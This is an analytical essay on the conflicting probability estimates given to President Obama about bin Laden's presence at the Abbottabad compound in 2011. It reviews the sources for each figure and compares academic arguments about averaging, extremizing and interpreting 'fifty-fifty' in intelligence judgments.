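# The Abbottabad Probability Estimates: What Obama Was Told About Bin Laden's Location and the Dispute over Numbers in Intelligence

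## What Obama was told in spring 2011

On May 1, 2011 (Washington time), US Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden, the founder of al-Qaeda and organizer of the September 11, 2001, attacks, in a raid on a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Barack Obama had ordered the raid without knowing whether bin Laden was there. In the preceding months, intelligence officers and advisers had estimated the chance, mostly between 40 and 95 percent, and Obama had come to describe the question as "fifty-fifty." Scholars of intelligence and decision-making have argued over the episode ever since. Some think the officials should have given him a single number, others that no number could have helped, and others that standard words such as "likely" would have been enough.

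### A circumstantial case

The CIA found the compound by following a courier known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Michael Morell, then the agency's deputy director, recounts in George Mason University's *On Eve of 9/11, Intelligence Insiders McRaven and Morell Describe the Hunt* that the CIA took two or three years after 2003 to learn the courier's real name and a couple more to find his phone number. After that, officers could follow him to Abbottabad.

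Analysts saw odd things at the compound, but no conclusive evidence that bin Laden lived there. The journalist Peter Bergen, who wrote a book on the search, says in WAMC's *The 'Manhunt' To Capture Osama Bin Laden* that analysts studied the clotheslines and worked out that a third family lived there, besides those of the courier and his brother. The household burned its trash and had no telephone or internet connection. Most days an older man walked in circles in the garden, partly under cover, and the analysts named him "the Pacer." No satellite captured his face, and nobody had a photograph of bin Laden at the site. Because bin Laden was about six foot four, CIA director Leon Panetta suggested measuring the man's shadow. Bergen says on Charles Schwab's podcast *Choiceology* that the resulting estimate put the Pacer's height between five foot four and six foot eight.

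A drug trafficker, a retired member of al-Qaeda or a rich recluse might live like that. The CIA's lead analyst on the case, whom press accounts call "John," went through five or six such alternatives with his team and found bin Laden the best explanation each time, according to a July 2011 Associated Press profile carried by Kompas. But the agency had also trusted a circumstantial case before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

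The figures that follow are estimative probabilities, which decision theorists call subjective probabilities. Each expresses how strongly an analyst believes a statement is true, given incomplete evidence. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) points out that when Morell said 60 percent, he was reporting his own belief and not a measurable property of the house. The intelligence literature also separates likelihood, which is how probable an analyst thinks a statement is, from confidence, which is how well founded the analyst thinks that judgment is. Analysts usually state confidence as low, moderate or high. Two people can both say 60 percent with different confidence if one has spent years on the case and the other an afternoon. Officials and reporters used the terms more loosely. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012), the best-known account of the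 deliberations, describes people placing their "confidence level" at about 80 percent, but that figure is a likelihood, as are all the percentages in this story.

### From the first lead to the order

CIA officers brought the lead to Morell in August 2010. Panetta remembers telling Obama that month. Nicholas Rasmussen, then the senior counterterrorism official on the National Security Council staff, dates the first briefing to September 10. His account appears in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a 2021 joint recollection with Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the raid. By December, Morell's team at the CIA's counterterrorism center was 60 percent confident that bin Laden lived in the compound, according to Time's *How It Went Down*. Around February, John told his superiors that the agency could keep trying but the information would probably not get much better.

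On March 14, 2011, Obama heard the intelligence and a military plan together for the first time with his full national security team present. Michael Vickers, the Pentagon's senior intelligence official, counts five meetings with the president between mid-March and the end of April. McRaven wanted dark nights, and his helicopters flew badly in hot, thin air, so if the mission did not happen in the first half of May, it would have had to wait about four months. Obama held the last full review on Thursday, April 28, and gave the order the next morning.

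Late in this sequence, a red team reviewed the evidence. Red teams test a conclusion by looking for other explanations of the same facts, and Bergen traces the CIA's habit of using them to the Iraq failure. This one involved Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, a separate agency whose terrorism analysis partly competes with the CIA's.

### The reported figures

The first numbers became public within days of the raid. Panetta said his analysts had calculated a 60 to 80 percent chance that bin Laden was in the compound, and William Saletan cited the estimate in Slate. Bob Woodward reported the same range in the *Washington Post*, along with a much lower figure from Leiter; emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011) quotes his article. In July Vickers talked to the makers of the film *Zero Dark Thirty*, and the government later released the transcript (Vickers 2011, *Transcript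 from background interview with Mark Boal and Katherine Bigelow*). Bergen's and Bowden's books followed in 2012, and that October Bowden gave a slightly different version of his own figures in WRVO's *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012).

| Whose estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there | Who reports it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| "John," CIA team leader | as high as 95% | Bowden's book, 2012, cited by Friedman and Zeckhauser |
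| "John" | as high as 80% | Associated Press in Kompas, July 2011 |
| One CIA analyst, unnamed | 90% | Panetta on Charles Schwab's podcast, years later |
| CIA analysts | 60–80% | Panetta in May 2011, reported in Slate |
| "Most people" | about 80% | Bowden's book, 2012, cited by Friedman and Zeckhauser |
| Vickers | 80% | Vickers himself, July 2011 |
| Morell | 60% | Vickers, July 2011; Bowden's book, 2012 |
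| Leiter | about 40% | Woodward, May 2011, quoted by emptywheel |
| Red team | one member 40%, the others 60–70% | Vickers, July 2011 |
| Red team | 40–60% | Bergen on WAMC, 2012; McRaven in CTC Sentinel, 2021 |
| The lowest estimates | 40% "or even 30" | Bowden's book, 2012, cited by Friedman and Zeckhauser |
| Some red-team members | as low as 20% | Bowden on WRVO, October 2012 |

Morell's estimate of 60 percent is the best supported, since Vickers and Bowden agree on it. John's is much less settled. The difference between 80 and 95 percent matters because an analyst expects to be wrong one time in five at 80 and one time in twenty at 95. According to WUSF (2014), Bergen and Bowden separately put the lead analyst at 90 or 95, which fits Panetta's memory of one analyst at 90. The Associated Press figure comes from polls Panetta took around the table at his regular meetings over many months,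 so John may have grown surer as the case developed. Nobody has published a dated series of his estimates that would settle the question. The 95 figure was circulating by July 2011, when Vickers mentioned a range of 40 to 95 percent without saying who gave the highest estimate.

Accounts differ on who gave the 40 percent estimate. Woodward attributes it to Leiter himself, Vickers to a single red-team member he calls "Mr Forty Percent," and Bergen and McRaven to the bottom of the team's range. All three versions probably refer to the same estimate. McRaven remembers Leiter telling Obama, at a meeting in late April, that his reviewers put the chance between 60 and 40 percent, and a listener could easily have taken away only the lower figure, as McRaven did. When he heard 40, he thought the mission was off. When someone objected that 40 percent was low, Leiter replied, in Woodward's account,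 that it was "38 percent better" than anything they had had before, which seems to mean that he rated earlier leads at about 2 percent. The figures of 30 and 20 percent have weaker support. Both come from Bowden, who gave one in print and the other on the radio within the same year.

Panetta's later recollection also conflates the chance that bin Laden was there with the wisdom of sending a team to find out. He describes some colleagues as at 60 percent "that we should go ahead" and others as below 50 because they thought the operation too risky. Someone could have been sure bin Laden was there and still opposed sending a team.

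### One meeting or several

Friedman and Zeckhauser, following Bowden, place all the estimates in a key discussion in March, when Obama asked his advisers to describe the uncertainty as clearly as they could. They add that other accounts agree on roughly that range. The March date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Vickers says the red team came in about two weeks before the raid. Bergen dates its findings to the last week and notes that they surprised people, because certainty ought to rise as a decision approaches. Bowden himself told WRVO that the lowest figures came from the red team. If so, nobody could have given Obama those figures in March. Perhaps other skeptics gave estimates of 30 or 40 percent that month and the red team reached similar numbers later. The simpler reading is that the famous range combines figures from several meetings over six weeks, and that Obama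 never heard all of them at once.

The accounts also disagree about what the red team was for and who proposed it. In WAMC's summary of Bergen, the CIA assembled people who had not worked on bin Laden and asked them to argue that he did not live in the compound. Vickers says that Leiter volunteered a team "to just reassess the intelligence," made up of analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Leiter's own center. McRaven remembers Obama asking Leiter for the review.

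This affects how much weight the low estimates deserve. If the team was told to argue against the conclusion, its 40 percent would partly reflect that assignment. If the members instead reviewed the evidence afresh with no side to take, their 40 to 60 percent would be a second opinion deserving about as much weight as the CIA's. Vickers's description is earlier and comes from a participant, but he also says the team tried to think of every alternative hypothesis, which is close to arguing the other side. Panetta refers loosely to "some red team stuff," so there may have been more than one such exercise, and Bergen and Vickers may be describing different ones.

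### Why the estimates differed

Obama asked Morell about the spread in the estimates. "People don't have differences because they have different intel," Morell replied, according to a *Vanity Fair* article by Bowden quoted in Wei's *Real life probability quiz*. Morell said everyone was looking at the same things but had different past experience. Analysts who had worked on counterterrorism over the previous five years were very sure of themselves after a run of successes against al-Qaeda's leadership in Pakistan, while officers who had served longer, including Morell, had lived through failures.

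Morell was thinking of the intelligence failure over Iraq. He had taken part in the analysis of Saddam Hussein's weapons and had seen at least 13 drafts on each question. He told Obama that the case for those weapons "wasn't just stronger—it was much stronger" than the case for bin Laden being in the compound. He also said that even if a human source had told the CIA directly that bin Laden lived there, he would still not go above 60 percent. This makes more sense as a limit on how far he now trusted any intelligence case than as a literal estimate, which would imply that an eyewitness report was worth nothing.

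The Associated Press profile offers some support for Morell's explanation. It says doubts were especially common among people who had been present for operations that went bad. It also mentions the CIA informant who, less than two years earlier, had seemed able to lead the agency to bin Laden's deputy but instead blew himself up at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, killing seven CIA employees. Still, Morell's explanation is one participant's view of his colleagues. If he was right, the estimates from 40 to 95 percent reflected different readings of the same evidence rather than different information, which affects how they should be combined.

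### Obama's own numbers

Obama first gave a probability publicly on *60 Minutes*, in an interview broadcast on May 8, 2011. "At the end of the day, this was still a 55-45 situation," he said, in the version Newsday printed, and he added that the government could not place bin Laden there definitively. His national security adviser, Tom Donilon, put the odds at 50/50 on talk shows the same day.

Obama was also using the even split by the time he talked to Bowden. In *The Point*, an extract from his book, Bowden reports that Obama told his advisers "This is 50-50" and describes him as only half sure. Obama complained to Bowden that he had been getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information, and Friedman and Zeckhauser also quote him as saying that the discussion had offered "not more certainty but more confusion." Bowden told WRVO that Obama had settled on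 this view fairly early, which would put it before the red team reported.

Obama used the phrase again in his memoir, *A Promised Land* (2020). Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was '50-50' certain about OBL's presence in Abbottabad*, quotes the words "50-50 call" and applies them to the final review of the options, though elsewhere in the article he applies the figure to the identity of the man in the compound. In the same passage, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, called it 51–49, but she was weighing whether to launch the raid, not estimating whether bin Laden was there. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, remembers Obama saying "It's a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it," according to Perry, in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, told Frontline it was always going to be a 50/50 call whether bin Laden was there. Friedman and Zeckhauser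 read Obama's phrase as a probability estimate, but Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, does not.

### How good the record is

These accounts come from interviews and memoirs, and nearly every speaker already knew when they spoke that bin Laden had been there. Some also had a reason to stress the odds against them. Saletan suspected this within two weeks of the raid. He compared Panetta's 60 to 80 percent, Obama's 55-45 and Donilon's 50/50 and remarked, "As the number shrinks, the legend grows." He thought the gamble was overstated because the CIA already knew that bin Laden's associates ran the compound, and the SEALs could expect to seize valuable papers even if bin Laden was away.

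In the London Review of Books in 2015, Seymour Hersh wrote that the courier story was false, that a former Pakistani intelligence officer had sold the CIA the location, and that a DNA sample had confirmed bin Laden's identity before the raid. If he was right, the doubt behind all these percentages was gone by the time Obama acted. His main source was one unnamed retired official, and former US officials rejected the story, though The Intercept (2015) cautioned that readers should know those officials' record for truthfulness before believing them.

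Documents could settle some of the smaller conflicts, but few are public. In January 2013 the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that collects declassified records, found that most of the official record was still secret. Its summary of the available papers lists the Vickers transcript but no red-team report and no notes of the meetings with Obama. The CIA would not confirm the existence of "Anatomy of a Lead," a September 2010 memo on the courier.

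In February 2026, Columbia University published an oral history of the Obama presidency containing 462 interviews (Zuloaga, 2026). The University of Virginia's Miller Center has released its own collection, from which Perry takes Gates's recollection. These interviews come about fifteen years after the events. Written records are being released more slowly. In April 2026, McClure (2026), of the National Archives, notified the White House of a plan to open records on the raid and the disposal of bin Laden's body. Of 8,007 items, the archivists would withhold 4,885 completely and release another 649 only in part. All the records proposed for release are unclassified, so they are unlikely to include a red-team assessment.

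Few written records of the meetings may exist. Rasmussen says they had no written agendas and appeared on calendars only as "meeting," and that officials were forbidden to brief their staff when they returned to their agencies. He and McRaven both warn that they may misremember the order of events. But Rasmussen remembers sitting in the back row, "furiously taking notes."

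## The case for giving the president one number

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist at Harvard, think Obama's advisers should have combined their estimates before presenting them. They argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single probability, so officials lose nothing by stating it. They think officials who also want to convey how tentative the number is should say how much it might change if the president waited for more intelligence.

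### A bet against an urn

The argument assumes that a belief about a unique event has a numerical value, even though nobody can rerun spring 2011 and count how often bin Laden turns up in the house. Friedman and Zeckhauser address this with a standard thought experiment from decision theory. Suppose you can choose between two bets for the same prize. You win the first if a certain foreign leader loses power by the end of the year, and the second if you draw a red marble from an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. If you prefer the urn, you must think the leader's chance of losing power is at most 30 percent, and if you prefer the other bet, you must think it is at least 30 percent. Your probability is the share of red marbles that would leave you with no preference between the bets.

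An intelligence officer could make the same comparison. An officer who would rather bet that bin Laden is in the compound than bet on drawing a red marble from an urn with 55 red marbles, but would choose the urn if it had 65, believes the chance he is there is about 60 percent, even without having thought of it as a percentage. Friedman and Zeckhauser use these hypothetical bets to show that even a belief based on ambiguous evidence commits a person to preferring some bets over others.

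### From several estimates to one

Suppose the president hears estimates of 40 and 80 percent and finds them equally believable. His position is like drawing a marble from one of two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent, without knowing which is which. His chance of drawing red is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60. Any other answer would give one estimate more weight, which contradicts the premise that he trusts them equally. The same reasoning applies to a single analyst who says "somewhere between 40 and 80" and has no reason to prefer one part of the range.

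Analysts usually have some reason to find one estimate more credible than another. The courier had reportedly told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before." Friedman and Zeckhauser suppose that the chance bin Laden was in the house might be about 80 percent if the courier meant al-Qaeda, and 40 percent if analysts had misread the remark. An analyst who finds the first reading twice as credible would give it a weight of two-thirds and the second a weight of one-third. The combined estimate is then ⅔ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.40, or about 67 percent.

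Friedman and Zeckhauser average four of the advisers' reported estimates, 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent, treating all of them as equally credible. The result is 69 percent, well above the fifty-fifty that Obama settled on.

### Where caution belongs

Many people resist this arithmetic because they dislike unclear odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the pattern in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles, and another holds red and black in an unknown mix. People will often pay more to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. This implies that they think each color has less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Scholars call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion, and Friedman and Zeckhauser regard it as a fallacy.

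They also object that analysts who shade their estimates out of caution lower the probability of a welcome event, such as having found bin Laden, and raise the probability of an unwelcome one, such as an imminent attack. A president who received both estimates would have to guess how much caution had changed each one.

They would have the president be cautious in weighing the outcomes instead. If a failed raid would do as much harm as a successful one would do good, a raid is worth ordering at any probability above 50 percent. If failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, the threshold rises to 75 percent, because at that point the expected harm, 0.25 × 3, equals the expected good, 0.75 × 1. A president with those values could accept an estimate of 69 percent and still decide against the raid.

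Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) makes more room for disagreement among advisers than their 2014 article did. It still reports that most decision theorists consider ambiguity aversion misguided, but adds that officials may have ethical and political reasons to want solid evidence and broad agreement before doing harm, much as most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury to convict. Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested how 223 national security professionals at the National War College responded to these factors. One scenario was a proposed raid on a compound that might hold hostages. The researchers varied the probability between 60 and 75 percent and, separately, whether the analysts disagreed, how much reliable evidence they had and whether their estimate might change. Both the probability and disagreement among the analysts affected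 support for acting. By the strict logic of the 2014 article, some of the response to disagreement would count as ambiguity aversion.

### How solid is 69 percent?

The average depends on which estimates are included and how they are weighted, which the urn example does not settle. It counts each distinct figure once, although Bowden wrote that most people were near 80. If ten people had spoken, with seven at 80 and one each at 40, 60 and 95, the average would have been about 76. Nobody has published such a count, and counting each person equally would be misleading if the seven had simply adopted the CIA team's view, because they would have contributed one opinion between them. The 95 is also uncertain. If the lead analyst's figure was 80, as the Associated Press profile suggests, the four-way average falls to 65.

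Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the red team's 40 percent estimate less weight because, as they understand it, the team had orders to play devil's advocate. The other three estimates average 78 percent. But accounts of those orders conflict. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn described a History channel documentary in which Obama convened the team to take a fresh look at the evidence. According to Dawn, the team doubted the CIA's conclusion mainly because it did not believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors. A team told to argue the other side would also have given reasons, but this one is specific and deserved an answer on its merits.

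The highest figure, 95, may also be unreliable. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention that some people thought the lead analyst had read the evidence too hopefully, and suggest that the 95 may have been a tactic to push Obama into acting. Dropping both the 40 and the 95 gives an average of 70, almost the same as the original 69, while dropping only the red team's 40 raises it nine points, to 78. The averages here range from 65 to 78, which casts doubt on fifty-fifty as a summary of the advisers' views but does not establish 69 as the right figure.

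According to Friedman, Morell told Obama that he was deliberately setting his estimate of 60 percent a little low because he remembered Iraq. If Morell lowered it merely to be safe, he made the mistake that Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against. If he had learned from Iraq that circumstantial cases are wrong more often than they seem to be, 60 percent was simply his best estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that his skepticism could have been either a bias or a useful correction.

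### What waiting was worth

Obama could not have judged from a single probability whether another month of surveillance was likely to produce new information. The usual labels of low, moderate and high confidence would not have helped him judge this either, since they describe evidence that analysts already have. By April 2011 the CIA had tried nearly every available way of learning about the compound, so an analyst could have had low confidence in an estimate and still expected it not to change.

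Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to report responsiveness, meaning how far an estimate might move within a set time if officials kept gathering information. They illustrate it with three hypothetical briefings. In each, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent today and describe where their estimate might stand at the end of the month.

| Briefing | Possible estimates in a month | Expected later estimate |
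|---|---|---|
| No information forthcoming | 60, 70 or 80%, all equally likely | 20 + 23.3 + 26.7 = 70% |
| Small-scale shifting | 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance), 80% (75% chance) | 0 + 10 + 60 = 70% |
| Potentially decisive information | 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance), 100% (35% chance) | 0 + 35 + 35 = 70% |

(A footnote in the article attaches the sums for the last two briefings to the wrong scenarios, but the totals are right.)

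An analyst's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to give later. An analyst who expects to say 80 percent next month already has grounds for saying 80 today, just as investors who expect a share price to rise will buy now and push it up. Supervisors can use this to catch contradictions. If an analyst says 70 percent but describes future estimates that average 80, one of the two statements is wrong.

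The briefings differ in how much the president gains by waiting. We can measure this by scoring a raid that finds bin Laden as +1, a raid that misses him as −1 and no raid as 0. Raiding immediately at 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the first briefing, every possible later estimate is above 50 percent, so the president would order the raid whatever he learned, and waiting gains him nothing. In the second, waiting gives him a 5 percent chance of learning that the house is the wrong one, which raises the expected score to 0.45. In the third, that chance is 15 percent and the expected score rises to 0.55.

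Delay also gives bin Laden time to leave. If the United States would notice his departure and cancel the raid, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing him that month exceeds about 11 percent in the second briefing, or about 27 percent in the third. These scores are only illustrative, since a real president would not value success and failure equally.

In their 2018 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of uncertainty that changed between fall 2010 and spring 2011, and that this change decided the matter for Obama. The second claim is plausible, but the first overlooks the red team, whose late review widened the range of opinion without any new intelligence. Similarly, in the first briefing, further study of the same evidence could move the estimate down to 60 percent or up to 80 percent.

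In a July 2014 public radio interview, which WUSF carried as *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman explained how he would have put all this to Obama. He would have said that the chance was 65 percent, that people disagreed, with estimates from 40 to 95 percent, and that after about nine months of tracking and some 40 intelligence reviews, "This is probably the best we're going to do." When the host, Robert Siegel, asked whether a president would immediately want to know who held the low view, Friedman replied, "It would and it should."

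Friedman offered the 65 percent figure as an example and did not show how he had weighted the estimates. In the 2014 article, he and Zeckhauser want the president to receive one probability and one judgment of responsiveness, with the disagreements already resolved, but in his radio script Friedman included the spread of estimates so that Obama could ask about it. Including the spread seems better, because the average depends so much on whose estimates one trusts.

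### If the advisers had known different things

Averaging works best when everyone is interpreting the same evidence. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who studies forecasting, imagines that every adviser at the Abbottabad meeting tells Obama 75 percent. If they have all shared their information, Obama should conclude 75 percent too. But suppose one has satellite images, another has broken codes, a third has spies and a fourth has phone data, and none knows what the others know. Their combined evidence is then stronger than any one adviser's, so the right answer is above 75 percent. How far above depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the example leaves open.

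The reason is easier to see in odds, where a probability of 75 percent is 3 to 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that, on a logarithmic scale, an expert's final odds equal the starting odds plus the strength of the evidence. In ordinary odds, independent pieces of evidence therefore multiply. If two advisers start at even odds and each finds independent evidence worth 3 to 1, their combined odds are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

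Forecasters can approximate this without pooling the evidence by averaging the forecasts and then moving the result further from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. One simple formula is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the average. If the average is 75 percent, the formula gives 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90 percent. The exponent of 2 is illustrative and fits the case of two advisers with entirely separate evidence. An exponent of 1.5 would give 84 percent, and an exponent of 1 would leave the forecast at 75 percent.

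Researchers estimate the exponent from past forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe doing this in the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast more than 500 world events for a US intelligence research agency. An exponent above 1 moved the combined forecast toward 0 or 100 percent, and one below 1 moved it toward 50 percent. Obama's advisers had no comparable record, so anyone extremizing their 69 percent would have had to guess the exponent. A guess of 2 would have produced 83 percent.

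The formula can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and rises to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and rises to 40 percent. If their evidence is independent, combining it with the 5 percent prior gives about 84 percent. The average of their estimates is 35 percent, and squaring its odds would lower it to 22 percent. For this reason, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) defines extremizing more precisely as moving away from the prior probability, which here is 5 percent.

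Morell's remark that everyone was "looking at the same things" weakens the case for extremizing the Abbottabad estimates. If he was right, the advisers were close to Tetlock's clones, and there was no unshared evidence for extremizing to account for. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the same remark to justify plain averaging. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) supports slight extremizing as a general rule, but its proof applies when some forecasters have more information than others. People can also bring different knowledge to the same file. An officer who has spent a career with human sources may learn more from an informant's report than a specialist in intercepted signals would. That might justify extremizing slightly, but not nearly as much as raising 75 percent to 90.

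There is also a reason to lower the high estimates. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 probability judgments by 1,894 national security officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. But these were quick survey answers, and the CIA had worked on Abbottabad for months. Friedman also cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts were underconfident. The survey therefore doesn't show how far to discount a 95 percent estimate from an experienced team leader, but it is a reason to be wary of pushing that estimate closer to 100.

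### Exaggeration and hidden alternatives

An analyst who knows that the estimates will be averaged has a reason to exaggerate. If four analysts are weighted equally, one who believes 75 percent but says 95 raises the average by five percentage points. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that no procedure removes this temptation, but they argue that most analysts take pride in their professionalism, that colleagues can give less weight to anyone they catch exaggerating, and that presidents already face the problem when they hear the estimates separately. They suggest appointing a "synthesizer," who would judge the credibility of the estimates without doing any of the analysis.

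This would help only if the synthesizer could tell exaggeration from conviction, which is hard to do with an estimate like the 95 percent. Forecasting tournaments discourage exaggeration by scoring people over many questions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) used a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. But an analyst who has spent years looking for bin Laden may care far more about one raid than about a long-run score.

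Another objection is that a single number hides the alternatives, a problem intelligence officers call single-outcome forecasting. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that this objection confuses outcomes with probabilities. Analysts should describe each possible outcome, such as the number of casualties in an operation or the size of a foreign arsenal, and give each its own probability rather than reduce them all to one figure. They should average only competing estimates of the probability of the same outcome.

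A 69 percent chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad house would have been an incomplete briefing even if everyone had accepted the number. The other 31 percent covered very different situations. If another senior member of al-Qaeda lived there, a raid could still have captured him and his papers. If the house belonged to a rich recluse with no connection to terrorism, the SEALs would have attacked a private family in a country that had not agreed to the operation. The published accounts give many estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, but none for either of these alternatives.

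## What Obama meant by "fifty-fifty"

Averages of the advisers' reported estimates range from 65 to 78 percent, but Obama told the room it was a coin flip. Scholars disagree about whether he was estimating the probability. If he was, his estimate was probably too low, but he may not have made an error if he meant only that nobody knew whether bin Laden was there.

### A low estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser take the phrase literally, to mean that Obama put the chance at about 50 percent. They think he could have reached that figure only by giving the lowest estimates more weight than they deserved. They suggest he did so because of the caution they warn analysts against and a habit of answering "fifty-fifty" to complicated questions whatever the evidence. They believe that hearing a range of estimates encourages both.

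Surveys that ask for probabilities tend to collect too many 50s, and *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, argues that many people who give this answer mean that they don't know. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite this paper along with work by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2012), who found that intelligence forecasts of 50 percent were especially inaccurate.

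The survey research casts doubt on the literal reading. If people often say 50 when they mean "I don't know," Obama may have done the same, and then he wasn't underestimating the probability. The explanation from caution is also doubtful, because Obama seems to have settled on his view before the red team reported and so could not have given its low figures too much weight. Morell's 60 percent estimate and comparison with Iraq might have had a similar effect, however.

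### The Duke game

Tetlock imagines Obama, a college basketball fan, hearing the same numbers from friends before a game between Duke University and Ohio State. The friends put Duke's chances anywhere from 35 to 95 percent, with most near 75. Tetlock expects that Obama would have called this three to one for Duke. He concludes that Obama could think in fine degrees of probability, but may have assumed that doing so was impossible or improper for national security questions.

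*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives a fuller version. In a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*, Tetlock recalls the psychologist Amos Tversky saying that most people have only three settings for probability: "gonna happen," "not gonna happen," and "maybe." If Obama was thinking this way, he would have taken estimates of both 60 and 80 percent as "maybe" and used "fifty-fifty" to mean that.

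*The Superforecaster's Mindset*, a set of Knowt study notes on the chapter, summarizes other explanations that Tetlock and Gardner consider. Obama may have meant 50 percent literally and picked the figure arbitrarily. The disagreement may have bothered him so much that he fell back on an "ignorance prior," the equal odds that people assign to two possibilities when they know nothing that favors either. Or he may have decided that any substantial chance justified a raid, so the exact figure no longer mattered and he could end the discussion. Tetlock and Gardner find only this last explanation reasonable. They also report that people in Tetlock's tournaments who often answered 50 percent were less accurate than others, though this doesn't show that Obama had the same habit.

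The basketball comparison is unfair to Obama in one respect, because he had more reason to discount a 95 percent estimate from "John" than one from a Duke fan. Duke plays dozens of games a season, so anyone can check a fan's predictions against the results. Nobody had a similar record for CIA analysts identifying the occupants of suspicious houses, and everyone remembered that the agency had been badly wrong about Iraq.

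But completely discounting the advisers' judgment would put the chance that bin Laden lived in one particular house in Pakistan close to zero, not at 50 percent. Anyone who said 50 percent had already accepted much of the CIA's case. This also counts against the ignorance prior, since someone who knew nothing about the compound would have had no reason to think bin Laden was as likely to be there as not.

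### Deciding without knowing

John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, reject the literal reading of "fifty-fifty" in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They write that Obama was saying he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. He did not mean that the probability was 0.5, "still less that he planned to decide by tossing a coin." In a note, they say that Friedman and Zeckhauser misunderstood Obama, and they cite his later complaint about probabilities that disguised uncertainty.

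The episode illustrates the book's larger argument. Kay and King accept numerical probabilities for games of chance and for events that recur often enough to produce good data. They think such numbers mislead in one-off situations, where nobody can list every possible outcome or count how similar cases turned out. They defend Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defense secretary, whom many people mocked for his 2002 remark about "unknown unknowns." They explain that Obama heard so many percentages because analysts had to express their confidence that way after the failure over Iraq. Morell's explanation of the spread gives their argument some support, because if the estimates varied with the officers' careers, they reflected differences among Obama's advisers as well as the evidence about the compound.

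Friedman and Zeckhauser also distinguish roulette, where the odds are known, from intelligence work, where there is no objectively right figure. But they argue that Obama had to choose, and that any choice implies a judgment of the odds, whether or not he named a number. He would presumably not have sent the SEALs on a 2 percent chance, so by ordering the raid he treated the chance as high enough.

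This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a president can do without odds, but it proves less than Friedman and Zeckhauser want. Ordering the raid shows only that Obama thought the chance was above some minimum, which depended on how he weighed success against failure. It does not show whether he believed 50, 55 or 69 percent. Hypothetical bets against an urn could in principle narrow this down, but a skeptic could reply that a president asked to bet on either the compound or an urn with 62 red marbles will make up a preference on the spot.

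The argument from unknown unknowns is also weaker here than it may seem, because bin Laden was either in the compound or not. Friedman and Zeckhauser set aside questions whose possible answers nobody can list, which they say are common in intelligence. The open-ended questions here were who else might live in the compound and how Pakistan would react. Tetlock accepts that some probabilities can't be estimated precisely, and says he can do little better than "somewhere between .0001 and .9999" for the probability of intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way. The CIA knew far more than that about the compound. In Tetlock's tournaments, which also dealt with one-off political events, the best forecasters could distinguish more than seven degrees of uncertainty.

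Bergen made a simpler objection on PBS NewsHour in 2012. He said people threw percentages around, but in the end they were "either going to be 100 percent right or 100 percent wrong." That is true of the outcome, but the percentages described what the advisers had reason to believe before the raid. A marble drawn from an urn will also be either red or not, yet anyone betting on red would rather have 80 red marbles in the urn than 20. Bergen himself was struck by Morell's comparison with Iraq, which makes sense only if uncertainty comes in degrees.

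### What else Obama said

Obama's full answer to Bowden, which Wei quotes, is hard to reconcile with Kay and King's general skepticism. Obama said that a president is "always dealing with probabilities," gave the economic crisis and the decision to shoot at a pirate as examples, and added that he was used to hearing probabilities from advisers. He then complained that "in this situation" the probabilities had disguised uncertainty. In their account of the episode, Kay and King quote the complaint but leave out what came before it. In the full answer, Obama criticizes the numbers he heard about Abbottabad, but he does not suggest that probabilities are useless for single events.

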